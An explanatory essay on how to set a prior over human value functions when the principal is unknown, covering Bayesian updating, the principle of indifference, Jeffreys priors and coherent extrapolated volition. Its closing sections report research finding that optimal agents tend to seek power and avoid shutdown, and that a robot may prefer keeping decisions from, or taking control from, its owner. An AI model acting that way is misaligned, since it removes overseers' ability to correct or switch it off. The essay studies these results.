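# Choosing a prior over human value functions when it is not known whose values to learn

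## What is a prior over human value functions, and when is one needed?

In value learning, designers give an artificial intelligence system several possible descriptions of what people want, rather than a goal fixed in advance. The system uses evidence, mostly what people do and say, to work out which description to act on. Until evidence arrives, it needs starting weights that set how seriously it takes each description compared with the others. These weights are its *prior*. Setting them is hard even when the system will serve one known person, and harder when the designer does not know whose values it should serve, because the weights must then cover differences between people as well as uncertainty about what each person values.

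A *value function* scores outcomes by how good they are for some person or moral view. Economists call it a utility function, and researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical score, call it a reward function. Those researchers also use "value function" in a different sense, to mean the total reward a program can expect from a given position. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, treats utility and reward functions as interchangeable so long as they can depend on the whole history of events. A *candidate* is a value function that the system treats as possibly the right one to serve, and the *principal* is the person or group whose values the designer built the system to serve.

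### Five people and three options

Take five people who face options X, Y and Z. Three of them hold value function A, one holds B and one holds C.

| Candidate | People who hold it | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The system must pick one option for one principal, who is among the five, and it does not know which of them it is. Suppose it treats each person as equally likely. Then A has a probability of 3/5, and B and C have 1/5 each. The expected value of an option is the average of its scores, with each score weighted by the probability of the candidate it comes from:

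- X: (3/5 × 10) + (1/5 × 0) + (1/5 × 0) = 6
- Y: (3/5 × 6) + (1/5 × 4) + (1/5 × 5) = 5.4
- Z: (3/5 × 0) + (1/5 × 10) + (1/5 × 10) = 4

X wins narrowly. The sum counts a 10 from A and a 10 from B as the same amount of good, although the units of a utility scale are arbitrary. It also leaves out spread. X gives the principal 10 with probability 3/5 and 0 with probability 2/5, while Y gives at least 4 whoever the principal is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that maximising an average reward is not enough when the variance is large, and recommends conservative behaviour or human review instead. The variance is 24 for X and 0.64 for Y, so that advice would favour Y, or asking the principal before acting.

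### How evidence changes the weights

Suppose the system now sees the principal choose Y when only X and Y are available. For each candidate, the *likelihood* is the probability of that choice if the candidate is the right one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the new weights add up to 1. The new weights are the *posterior*:

$$P(U \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{V} P(E \mid V)\,P(V)}$$

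where $U$ is a candidate, $E$ is the evidence and the sum runs over all the candidates $V$.

Choosing Y is a mistake for someone who holds A. If people choose against their own values one time in ten, the likelihood of this choice is 1/10 under A and 9/10 under B or C. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.06, 0.18 and 0.18, so the posteriors are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The expected values become about 1.4 for X, 4.7 for Y and 8.6 for Z, so this single choice moves the system from X to Z.

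The one-in-ten error rate is an invention. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a more common assumption, which makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. The probability that someone with utility function $u$ prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Under this formula, someone with value function A, which rates X 4 points above Y, would pick Y less than 2% of the time, and A's posterior probability would fall below 3% rather than to 1/7. So a designer who has chosen a prior still has to choose a model of how people turn values into choices, and that model can matter as much as the prior.

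Some of the prior's influence may remain no matter how much evidence is collected. B and C both rank Z first, Y second and X third. With a constant error rate, no choice between two options can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. Under the exponential formula, choices do distinguish B from C, but slowly, since a person with B picks Y over X 98.2% of the time and a person with C does so 99.3% of the time.

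A designer needs a prior when the system has to act before the evidence is available, or when the evidence cannot distinguish between the candidate value functions. She doesn't need one if every candidate ranks the same option first, because the decision is then the same however the candidates are weighted. Listing only the candidates she finds plausible still sets a prior, because it gives every omitted candidate a probability of zero, which updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise.

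### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey gave the idea its general form. Agents that learn by reinforcement maximise expected reward, and Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that because this goal does not match human goals, very capable agents of that type would often work at cross-purposes to people. His alternative, the value learner, holds a pool of utility functions and a probability for each one given the agent's history. In simplified notation, it picks the action

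$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h')\, U(h')$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, meaning everything the agent has done and observed, and $h'$ is a complete history that might follow if it takes action $a$. The inner sum is the average utility of $h'$ across all the utility functions in the pool, with each function weighted by its probability given $h'$. The outer sum averages this result over the possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. The prior is the probability of each $U$ when the history is empty.

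The inner weights depend on $h'$, the future history. The blog post *value learners and wireheading* explains why with the example of a sandwich-delivery drone, which must evaluate an action by the utility function it will have after the action if it is to behave sensibly. In the five-person example, if the system first asks the principal a question that reveals the right candidate, it can then deliver a 10 in every case, compared with an expected 6 from choosing X at once. The question is worth asking if doing so loses fewer than 4 points. An agent that scored the future with its present weights would wrongly choose X without asking. It would expect asking to lead to X three times in five and Z twice in five, and would value those results at 6 and 4. It would therefore value asking at 5.2, less than the 6 it expects from choosing X at once.

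Dewey claims that such an agent can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that its designers specify what counts as evidence about it, which is a large condition. The formula takes the probabilities of the utility functions as an input and does not specify their starting values. Later work kept much the same structure. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes value learning as a probability distribution over values that the agent updates on new information. Human behaviour also serves as evidence in assistance games. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes these as games in which a robot and a human share the human's reward function, but the robot does not at first know its details.

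### Not knowing what a person wants, and not knowing which person counts

Even when it is clear whom a system serves, it may be unclear what that person wants. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) considers this case. It assumes that a human could write out her preferences in full if she had enough time. With almost no time, she is uncertain which specification represents them, and this uncertainty gives a probability distribution over reward functions, each a possible description of the same person's preferences.

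London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, cite the philosopher Isaac Levi's point that someone may fail to reconcile her own values because she lacks time or because no unique trade-off between them exists. In the second case, she has no finished value function for a system to discover, however long it observes her. They consider uncertainty about one's own values underexplored compared with uncertainty about facts, which has a large literature.

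In the five-person example, the table gives everyone's values exactly, but the system doesn't know which person is its principal. A household robot would be in a similar position when it left the factory. 1X Technologies announced one in October 2025, the Neo, a $20,000 humanoid that can fold laundry, unload the dishwasher and water plants, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. One buyer might want the papers on the desk stacked neatly, while another knows where everything is and would be furious if the robot moved them. Even if the robot knew exactly what every household in the country wanted, it would not know which one it was in, so it would need weights over kinds of household until it learned something about its owners.

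Chatbots face this problem with every message from a stranger. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to. It suggests imagining 1,000 users who send the same message and choosing the response that would be the best policy for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little harm. Both judgements multiply the share of harmful senders by the harm they could do, just as the sums for X, Y and Z multiply a weight by a stake.

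### Weights as beliefs and weights as shares of influence

Suppose the robot has learned which household it is in. The parents want the television off at eight and the children do not. Even if the robot knows exactly what each person wants, it may still need to give each of them a numerical weight, which is a share of influence rather than a probability.

Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must specify on whose behalf the parts of a system act. If several stakeholders each supply an objective function, combining the functions is a problem of social choice, the theory of how groups reach decisions. The system cannot learn how much say each stakeholder ought to have just by observing what they want.

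Weights that represent people's shares can lead to the same initial choice as weights that represent beliefs about a single principal, but they respond differently to evidence. Suppose the system in the example serves all five people at once, with an equal say for each. The weights are again 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, the expected values are again 6, 5.4 and 4, and the system again chooses X. Now one of the five chooses Y over X. That choice moved the system to Z when the weights were beliefs about a single principal. Here it shows at most which person did the choosing, and everyone's share stays the same, so the system stays with X. The zeros in the table also change meaning. With a single unknown principal, X had a 2/5 chance of giving that person nothing, whereas with a group of five it is certain to give two people nothing.

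Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show how close the two readings are mathematically. They consider an agent whose policy is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy would do better for one principal without doing worse for another. Such an agent acts as if a weighted coin had decided whose problem it was solving, so one can read the principals' shares as the agent's subjective probabilities. The shares stay fixed if the principals agree about the facts, which is a classic result of the economist John Harsanyi, but change if they disagree.

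Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that always splits the cake gives each of them 20. A robot that gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour offers each an expected 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer that robot in advance. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight rises relative to Bob's by a factor of nine. Critch and Russell call this process "algebraically similar to, but meaningfully different from, Bayesian updating". Alice's weight rises because she won a bet, not because the robot discovered that it had been hers all along.

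So evidence can correct a belief about who the principal is and settle bets between people who jointly use a system, but it cannot show that a share was mistaken. People change shares through bargaining or moral argument. Someone who thinks there is a correct answer to who ought to count could also hold degrees of belief about that, but she would then need to explain what observation would make one answer more probable than another.

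Beliefs can also turn into shares of influence without anyone deciding that they should. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Perhaps 80% of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The training data do not record who gave which answer, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the grant to afford college lose a great deal. Training turned the 80%, a fact about who had signed up, into voting power. A manufacturer does something similar when it ships one policy to many homes. Choosing X is a gamble for any one robot, but if 1,000 households divide as the five people do, the company's choice of X leaves about 400 of them with nothing.

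The weights in a prior need different justifications depending on whether they are beliefs or shares of influence. If they are beliefs, a survey of likely owners is a good reason to change them, and a prior that fits the facts badly is wrong. If they are shares, the survey measures how many people hold each view, but not how much say those people should have. A designer who gives every candidate equal weight because nobody knows which one is right has given a reason for equal beliefs, but not yet for equal shares.

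## Does ignorance justify giving every candidate equal weight?

A designer who has no idea which candidate is right will probably start by giving them all equal weight. This follows the *principle of indifference*, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. Jacob Bernoulli stated a version of it in a book of 1713, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same idea in *Essay on probabilities*, where he defined an event's probability as the number of cases favourable to it divided by the number of all cases. His definition requires the cases to be "equally possible", meaning that we are equally undecided about them.

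The case for equal weights rests on symmetry. Suppose the designer has three sealed files and knows only that one of them describes her system's principal. She gives file 1 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If someone swaps the labels on files 1 and 2, and she still gives 1/2 to the file labelled "1", she has doubled that file's probability without learning anything about it. Giving each file 1/3 is the only assignment that stays the same under every swap. In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968) stated the general principle that someone who knows exactly as much about one problem as about another should assign the same starting probabilities in both.

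Ignorance can justify equal weights only while the person choosing the prior doesn't know what each candidate values. If she learns that one values clean kitchens and another values house fires, she will no longer be equally undecided between them.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes wanted a rule that would also work for someone who knows a little. He proposed choosing the prior with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

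$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, weights of 1/3 each have an entropy of 1.10, weights of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 have 0.95, and certainty has 0. Without further information, equal weights always maximize entropy. If a survey establishes that half of all buyers hold A, the weights that maximize entropy become 1/2 for A and 1/4 for each of the other two. The information has to be what Jaynes calls testable, meaning that one can check whether a proposed prior agrees with it. His example of untestable information is a report that someone called Jones was very pleased at a suggestion. Much of what a designer knows about people's values is also untestable in this sense.

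Jaynes defends the rule by counting. There are 756,756 ways to assign the three value functions to fifteen people so that five people have each function, but only 100,100 ways that give A to nine people and B and C to three each. The ratio between these counts grows exponentially with the number of people if the proportions stay the same. But this argument treats every assignment as equally likely, which applies the principle of indifference again, this time to assignments. People get their values from parents, neighbours and one another, so there is little reason to expect an even split. Jaynes accepts that the prediction can fail, and says a persistent failure shows that the calculation is missing some constraint.

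### Sinn's derivation

In *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason* (1980), the economist Hans-Werner Sinn tried to derive equal weights from two axioms about rational choice. The axiom of ordering requires that a person can rank the available gambles consistently. The axiom of independence applies to two gambles that give the same prize with probability 1 − p and different prizes with probability p. It requires her to rank the gambles in the same order as the two prizes that differ.

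Option X in the five-person example is a gamble of this kind, since it is worth 10 if A is the right candidate and nothing otherwise. Sinn's first step is to build artificial gambles by moving the prizes around:

| Ticket | If A is right | If B is right | If C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (option X) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The designer must now rank the tickets. If she preferred ticket 1 to ticket 2, she would have to think A more plausible than B, but by assumption she has no such opinion. So she is indifferent among all three.

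Sinn next introduces a random device with known odds, such as a fair three-sided die. If the decision maker gets ticket 1 whatever the die shows, the arrangement is equivalent to ticket 1. She values tickets 1 and 2 equally, so by independence, giving her ticket 2 instead when the die shows 2 doesn't change the arrangement's value. The same is true of giving her ticket 3 when the die shows 3. She therefore values ticket 1 exactly as much as a die roll that gives her an equal chance of each ticket.

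The last step is to work out the odds of winning on that roll. If A is right, only ticket 1 pays, and the die picks it one time in three. The same holds for B and ticket 2, and for C and ticket 3. So the chance of winning is 1/3, whatever the unknown probabilities are. Ticket 1, and therefore option X, is worth exactly as much to her as a known 1/3 chance of 10. The same steps work for any option and any number of candidates. They fix the probabilities but not her attitude to risk, so she could still prefer a safer option with a lower average.

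Someone who rejects the conclusion can deny either of two axioms. She can deny the ordering axiom by saying that she is unable to compare the tickets, not indifferent between them. Or she can deny independence by saying that the die is worth having because it turns unknown odds into known ones. Many people do prefer known odds. In an experiment Sinn discusses, people typically pay more to bet on a draw from an urn they know to be half black and half white than from an urn with an unknown mixture. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, and then has a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the urn contains. By Sinn's account, players typically say that the coin adds nothing to the unknown urn's value, and so contradict themselves. A player who said that it did add something would be consistent, and the derivation would not apply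 to her because she denies independence.

The derivation also requires that a prize be worth the same whichever possibility turns out to be true, and this condition matters more for value learning. Sinn illustrates it with a driver who has no idea whether he will have an accident that costs him $1,000. He would rather have a policy that pays $800 after an accident than a ticket that pays $800 if there is none. He prefers the policy because he needs the money more after an accident, but his choice could be mistaken for a belief that an accident is the likelier outcome. Sinn's remedy is to include the loss in the description of the prize. For value functions, the matching condition is that 10 points are as much good under A as under B, which is an assumption built into the five-person table.

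*Decision-making with partial information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2020) gives axioms for the more realistic case in which some odds are known. The decision maker keeps what is objectively known and applies the principle of indifference to the rest. All of these derivations, however, start from a list of possibilities that someone has already drawn up.

### Three ways to count five people

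A *partition* divides the possibilities into separate cases to be counted. The designer could partition the five people in at least three ways, giving equal weight to each person, to each distinct value function, or to each broad camp. There are two camps, since A ranks X first while B and C both rank Z first. If each camp gets equal weight, B and C split their camp's half equally.

| Equal weight for each | A | B | C | X | Y | Z | Choice |
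|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 6 | 5.4 | 4 | X |
| Distinct value function | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | Z |
| Camp | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 | Y |

So the same principle, applied to the same five people, recommends each of the three options in turn.

The number of distinct value functions also depends on how finely the designer measures. If she recorded scores to one decimal place, she might find that the three people who hold A rate Y at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1. There would then be five value functions instead of three, and weighting them equally would again favor X. If she recorded only rankings, B and C would merge, and the weights would be those of the two camps. Anyone who wanted a particular result could get closer to it by describing one side's views in more detail. Some decision rules that use no probabilities avoid this problem because they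 ignore duplicates.

Applying the principle of indifference to several partitions at once leads to contradiction. In an example from the University of Pittsburgh, an object of unknown colour is either red or not red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2, and the three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is more than 1. Value functions have no cases that cannot be divided further, since a score of 4 can always be split into 3.99 and 4.01, so we cannot avoid the contradiction by counting only such cases.

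Sometimes the facts determine which partition to use. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert calculated the chance of getting heads at least once in two tosses of a coin. Because a second toss is pointless once heads has come up, he listed three cases (heads; tails then heads; tails then tails) and arrived at 2/3. The right answer is 3/4, because the first case is twice as likely as either of the others. Laplace's remedy was to first reduce the cases to equally possible ones, such as the thirty-six results of throwing two dice.

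In value learning, the corresponding facts are about how the principal is selected. If someone draws one of the five people by lot, the right weights are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and a designer who gives each value function 1/3 repeats d'Alembert's mistake. But suppose a company sells one robot to each home, the three people who hold A live together, and the other two live alone. If the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three homes, the weights are 1/3 each and it should choose Z. A designer who knows the selection process does not need the principle of indifference to choose between partitions. If her question is which of the three value functions is morally correct, there is no selection process to determine the weights.

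Sinn says that d'Alembert was right to assign 1/3 to each case if he really saw no reason to think one more plausible than another, since the probabilities describe his opinion, not the coin. When several partitions seem equally good, Sinn treats the choice of partition as another uncertainty and gives each partition equal weight. For a puzzle in which two partitions give 1/3 and 1/2, he takes the average, 5/12.

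Averaging the three rows of the table in this way gives A a weight of about 0.478 and the others about 0.261 each. The expected values are then 4.778 for X, 5.217 for Y and 5.222 for Z, so Z wins by about 0.005 points. Without the row that counts value functions, X wins by 5.5 to 5.325. The designer must now choose which partitions to average instead of which one to use, and that choice is no easier to make from ignorance.

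### When values vary continuously

Real value functions differ by degrees, and the partition problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. The standard example comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked in 1888 how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circumference, 1/2 if the chord's midpoint is equally likely to lie anywhere along a radius, and 1/4 if the midpoint is equally likely to lie anywhere within the circle.

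Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, traces the problem to the need for a measure of size. Over a continuum, we can't assign probabilities one point at a time, so we have to give equal probability to sets of equal size. Intervals of numbers have a length, but there is no natural measure for a set of chords, and no obvious one for a set of value functions.

The household robot must decide whether to stack the papers on the desk. Its owner gives weight *w* to a tidy desk and 1 − *w* to finding everything where she left it, so the robot should stack the papers if *w* is above 1/2. If *w* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it should stack them is 1/2. If instead *w*² is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is 3/4, because *w* exceeds 1/2 whenever *w*² exceeds 1/4.

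Statisticians also choose between a quantity and its square when they describe how widely measurements vary. Statistics notes from Duke University present the standard deviation and its square, the variance, as two of several ways to express the same quantity. A prior that is uniform over one of these is generally not uniform over another, so anyone who adopts a uniform prior as the default has also chosen a scale.

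For the same reason, a uniform prior over rewards is not uniform over *policies*, the rules of behaviour that a system might follow. Suppose that stacking the papers scores 10*w*, leaving them alone scores 10(1 − *w*), and putting them in a labelled tray scores 6 with every owner. Stacking is best when *w* is above 0.6, leaving them is best when it is below 0.4, and the tray is best in between. A uniform prior over *w* therefore gives a 40% chance that stacking is the right policy, 40% that leaving the papers is, and 20% that the tray is. A uniform prior over *w*² gives 64%, 16% and 20%. Neither prior gives each policy a third, because a policy's probability is that of the set of rewards that make it best, and these sets differ in size. A designer may feel equally ignorant about what owners value and about what they would like the robot to do, but she can't give equal weight to every reward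 and also to every policy.

Jaynes thought that symmetry could settle such cases if one applied it to whole problems rather than to single events. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the size or position of the circle, so Jaynes required an answer that stays the same when the circle grows or moves, which leaves only 1/2. Shackel objects that Jaynes has replaced Bertrand's question with a narrower one. He also rejects applying indifference to the choice between ways of being indifferent, and concludes that the paradox still refutes the general principle. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* instead treats the principle's validity as undecided, because nobody has proved or disproved that a consistent set of rules for linking different descriptions of the same events exists.

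Jaynes conceded that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior. The designer must also specify which changes would leave her with an equivalent problem. For value functions, one such change is multiplying all of someone's scores by the same positive number, which doesn't affect what that person prefers. But no designer would consider the problem equivalent if the labels "the child is fed" and "the child is hungry" were swapped, so no designer is completely ignorant about human values.

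### What Jeffreys priors fix

In the 1930s Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that does not depend on the choice between *w* and *w*². Its density at each value of *w* is proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in *w*:

$$p(w) \propto \sqrt{I(w)}, \qquad I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w^2} \log f(\text{data} \mid w)\right]$$

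Two designers who use this rule, one working with *w* and the other with *w*², will end up with the same beliefs about owners. According to notes from Duke University, this is because the rule measures the distance between two values of *w* by how different the data they lead to would be. Relabeling the values doesn't change that distance.

A drawback of Jeffreys's rule is that the prior depends on what data the designer expects. Suppose the robot will watch an owner choose between stacked and unstacked papers, and that she chooses by the exponential formula for noisy choices, with scores out of 10. Jeffreys's rule then gives a probability of about 56% that *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, because her choices are most sensitive to *w* in that range. If her choices were ten times noisier, the probability would be about 21%, close to the 20% of a uniform prior. It would be odd for the robot's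 prior about how much people care about tidy desks to depend so heavily on how carelessly they choose, since these are separate questions.

The rule also has known problems as an all-purpose method. Berger (2025) notes that it works very well for a single unknown quantity but gives a wrong answer in the textbook problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution. The rule doesn't help when the candidates form a short list like A, B and C, because there is no continuous quantity to rescale. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) reports that Jeffreys himself came to regard such priors as conventions rather than as the unique representation of ignorance.

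### Counting people

One appealing convention is to give each person equal weight. A designer can turn one value function into five by describing it more finely, but this doesn't change the number of people. Harsanyi also weighted people equally in his argument, which assumes an equal chance of being anyone.

The best-known proposal to base an AI system's goals on such a count is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The system would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives every living person's extrapolated wishes equal weight. It reserves the scheme for an extremely advanced system whose builders are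 confident they can align it, and advises against trying it on the first such system.

Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone have little to do with ignorance. He thinks that programmers are ordinary people who have done nothing to earn a larger vote. He also asks what we would advise programmers whose values we detest, if they honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. In his example, al-Qaeda programmers consider how an atheistic American Jew should build such a system. They cannot expect him to include only Islam, so they would tell him to include the whole world, and he could tell them the same. A rule that each side would recommend to the other also gives them less to fight over. A mistake about whom to include need not be permanent, since the people counted at the start could decide to extend the vote, for instance to chimpanzees.

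Equal inclusion doesn't mean the largest group wins. Yudkowsky allows a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity to outweigh a slight, confused one held by 60%. In the five-person example, three people want X and two want Z, all equally strongly, so the system has no agreement to act on unless some of them would change their minds on reflection.

It is harder to decide who should be counted. Arbital leaves out animals because we might be wrong to include them, their extrapolated wishes might be appalling, and humans who care about animals can use their own share to protect them. It admits that the first two reasons would equally allow the system's builders to leave out everyone else, so it relies on the third, and adds that animals neither sponsor the project nor get angry at being excluded. It leaves out the dead partly because they can't complain. Infants and uncontacted tribes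 can't complain to the programmers either, but Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people would be a much worse way to treat someone, they will live in the future that results, and their relatives might take offence. These are decent reasons, but the first is a moral judgement about who matters, and a head count was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

Arbital also argues that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, a choice that people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out. A commenter on the page disagrees and lists several rivals: counting every creature whose wishes can be extrapolated, everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, or weighting people by their current influence. The commenter doubts that any of these stands out enough to end the argument. Equal weights would also sharply reduce the influence of nearly every researcher,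 investor and regulator involved, so they seem poorly suited to stopping powerful people from fighting over the system.

Yudkowsky himself raises another objection, which is that 80% of people might turn out to be selfish even after all that reflection, and might vote to strip the other 20% of any say. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to write protections into the starting rules, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. At most, he would let someone look at the result and switch the system off. Arbital goes further and would let the people who contributed to the project vote the result down, with votes weighted by contribution. The system would then run the process again without the parts of anyone's extrapolated wishes that would disregard other people if given unchecked power.

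## What happens if every possible value function is a candidate?

A head count covers only the values that living people hold, and a short list covers only those the designer thought of. Updating cannot give any probability to a candidate she left out, so she might include every possible value function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a set of this kind, containing every function that gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The simplest prior over such a set treats each score as an independent draw from a uniform distribution over that range. This prior has the maximum possible entropy.

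### Why the uniform prior gives no reason to act

Every value function R in the set has an opposite, −R, which reverses the sign of every score. If R gives an outcome 0.8, then −R gives it −0.8. The uniform prior treats the two as equally likely, so the good a policy would do under R exactly cancels the harm it would do under −R:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V_R(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}V_{-R}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}V_R(\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}V_R(\pi) = 0$$

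$V_R(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ under the value function $R$. The whole set divides into pairs, $R$ and $-R$, under which a policy has opposite values. If the prior gives both members of each pair the same probability, every policy has an expected value of zero, so a robot with this prior has no more reason to feed a child than to let it go hungry.

Any prior that gives R and −R the same weight has this effect, even if it isn't flat. The scale makes no difference. If scores ran from 0 to 10, as in the five-person example, the opposite of R would be 10 − R, and X, Y and Z would each have an expected value of 5.

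Evidence helps very little, because each outcome's score is independent of the others and the robot would have to learn about every outcome separately. If it learns that its owner would like the kitchen to be clean on Monday, the expected score of a clean kitchen on Tuesday is still zero.

### Ignorance as a reason to keep options open

Things change if the system expects to learn R before it has to choose. Suppose that X, Y and Z are all available and that each has an independent score between −1 and 1. If the system commits now, it can expect 0. If it waits until it knows the scores, it can take the best of the three. The best of $n$ scores is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $((x+1)/2)^n$. The average of the best score is therefore

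$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

| Options still open | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

Three open options are worth 0.5 and a single one is worth nothing, so the system should give up as much as 0.5 points to avoid committing now. Going from three options to two lowers that value by about 0.17, and going from two to one lowers it by 0.33. The system therefore has a reason to avoid irreversible steps, under the same prior that earlier gave it no reason to do anything.

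This reason lasts only while the system has something to learn. If it has a one-in-ten chance of finding out R, keeping three options open is worth 0.05, and if it has no chance, keeping them open is worth zero again. A comment in *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the same point more generally, that uncertainty over reward functions makes a difference only while there is still information to gain.

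The value of open options also depends on how the designer counts them. If she splits Z into two versions that differ only in the colour of a folder, and gives each an independent score, the resulting four options are worth 0.6. By the same arithmetic, a choice among 99 shades of wall paint is worth 0.98, while a choice between living and dying is worth 0.33. The partition problem therefore also affects how hard the system will work to preserve one kind of choice at the expense of another.

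### Power as average attainable value

The average of the best attainable score is close to a definition of power that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For each reward function R, they take the optimal value of a state, which is the most reward that an agent starting there could expect. They subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and average the result over a distribution $D$ of reward functions:

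$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction in front keeps the measure finite when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state has a power of 2/3 if the agent can either stay there or move to one other state and stay in that one. These figures are the expected value of one draw and of the larger of two draws. On a scale from −1 to 1 they become 0 and 1/3, as in the table above.

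Turner and colleagues considered a population of agents, each of which knows its own reward function. But the same average applies to a single system that will learn its reward function only after it arrives in a state. If such a system has a uniform prior and expects to learn its reward function, it would head for the states where it has the most power.

Turner and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on the uniform distribution. If one door leads to a single lasting outcome and another leads to a choice of two, there are six ways to assign three different scores to the outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is behind the second door. They extend this argument to show that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is one outcome and staying on leaves many. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, an agent that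 maximises its average reward will tend to avoid dying under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. The result also relies on a form of the principle of indifference, because "most" means most of the possible rearrangements of the scores, each counted once, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier than others.

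Ignorance makes the system avoid breaking things, but it also gives the system a reason to avoid being switched off, which is awkward for a designer who hoped ignorance would make it cautious. The value of keeping options open also depends on who will choose among them. Suppose the robot could either keep X, Y and Z open for itself until it learns R, or leave the choice to its owner. If she always picks what is best for her, the options are worth 0.5 either way. If one time in ten she picks one of the other two at random, they are worth 0.425 when she chooses, and a robot that expected to learn R perfectly would rather keep the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, that a robot which best served people's preferences would take control away from people who choose irrationally. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises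 a related worry about moral uncertainty. An AI that was good at philosophy might decide to accumulate generally useful resources until someone had solved moral philosophy, and to protect its own options rather than serve human interests.

Another approach is to make the system protect the person's options. Turner and colleagues cite research on *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of how much someone's actions can influence what they later observe. In a two-player game, agents that maximised the human's empowerment were helpful, while one that minimised it behaved like an adversary. Protecting options is attractive when the designer doesn't know whose values to serve. An assistant that unlocks doors, fixes the car and keeps papers where people can find them is useful to most owners without having to guess what they will do with the car.

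Such an assistant still depends on a choice of prior. Turner and colleagues point out that their measure changes with the distribution, and that a distribution concentrated on a dead end gives the dead end the greatest power. Some people also want fewer options, such as a drinker who asks a friend to lock the liquor cabinet. In a household, whoever holds the television remote has options that the others lack, so a system that expands one person's choices may shrink another's, and it would still need to know whose choices to expand.

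### At least half the worst possible regret

A designer might look for a policy that would do tolerably well whatever R turned out to be, instead of relying on averages. A policy's *regret* under a value function is the difference between the best result available under that function and the result the policy obtains.

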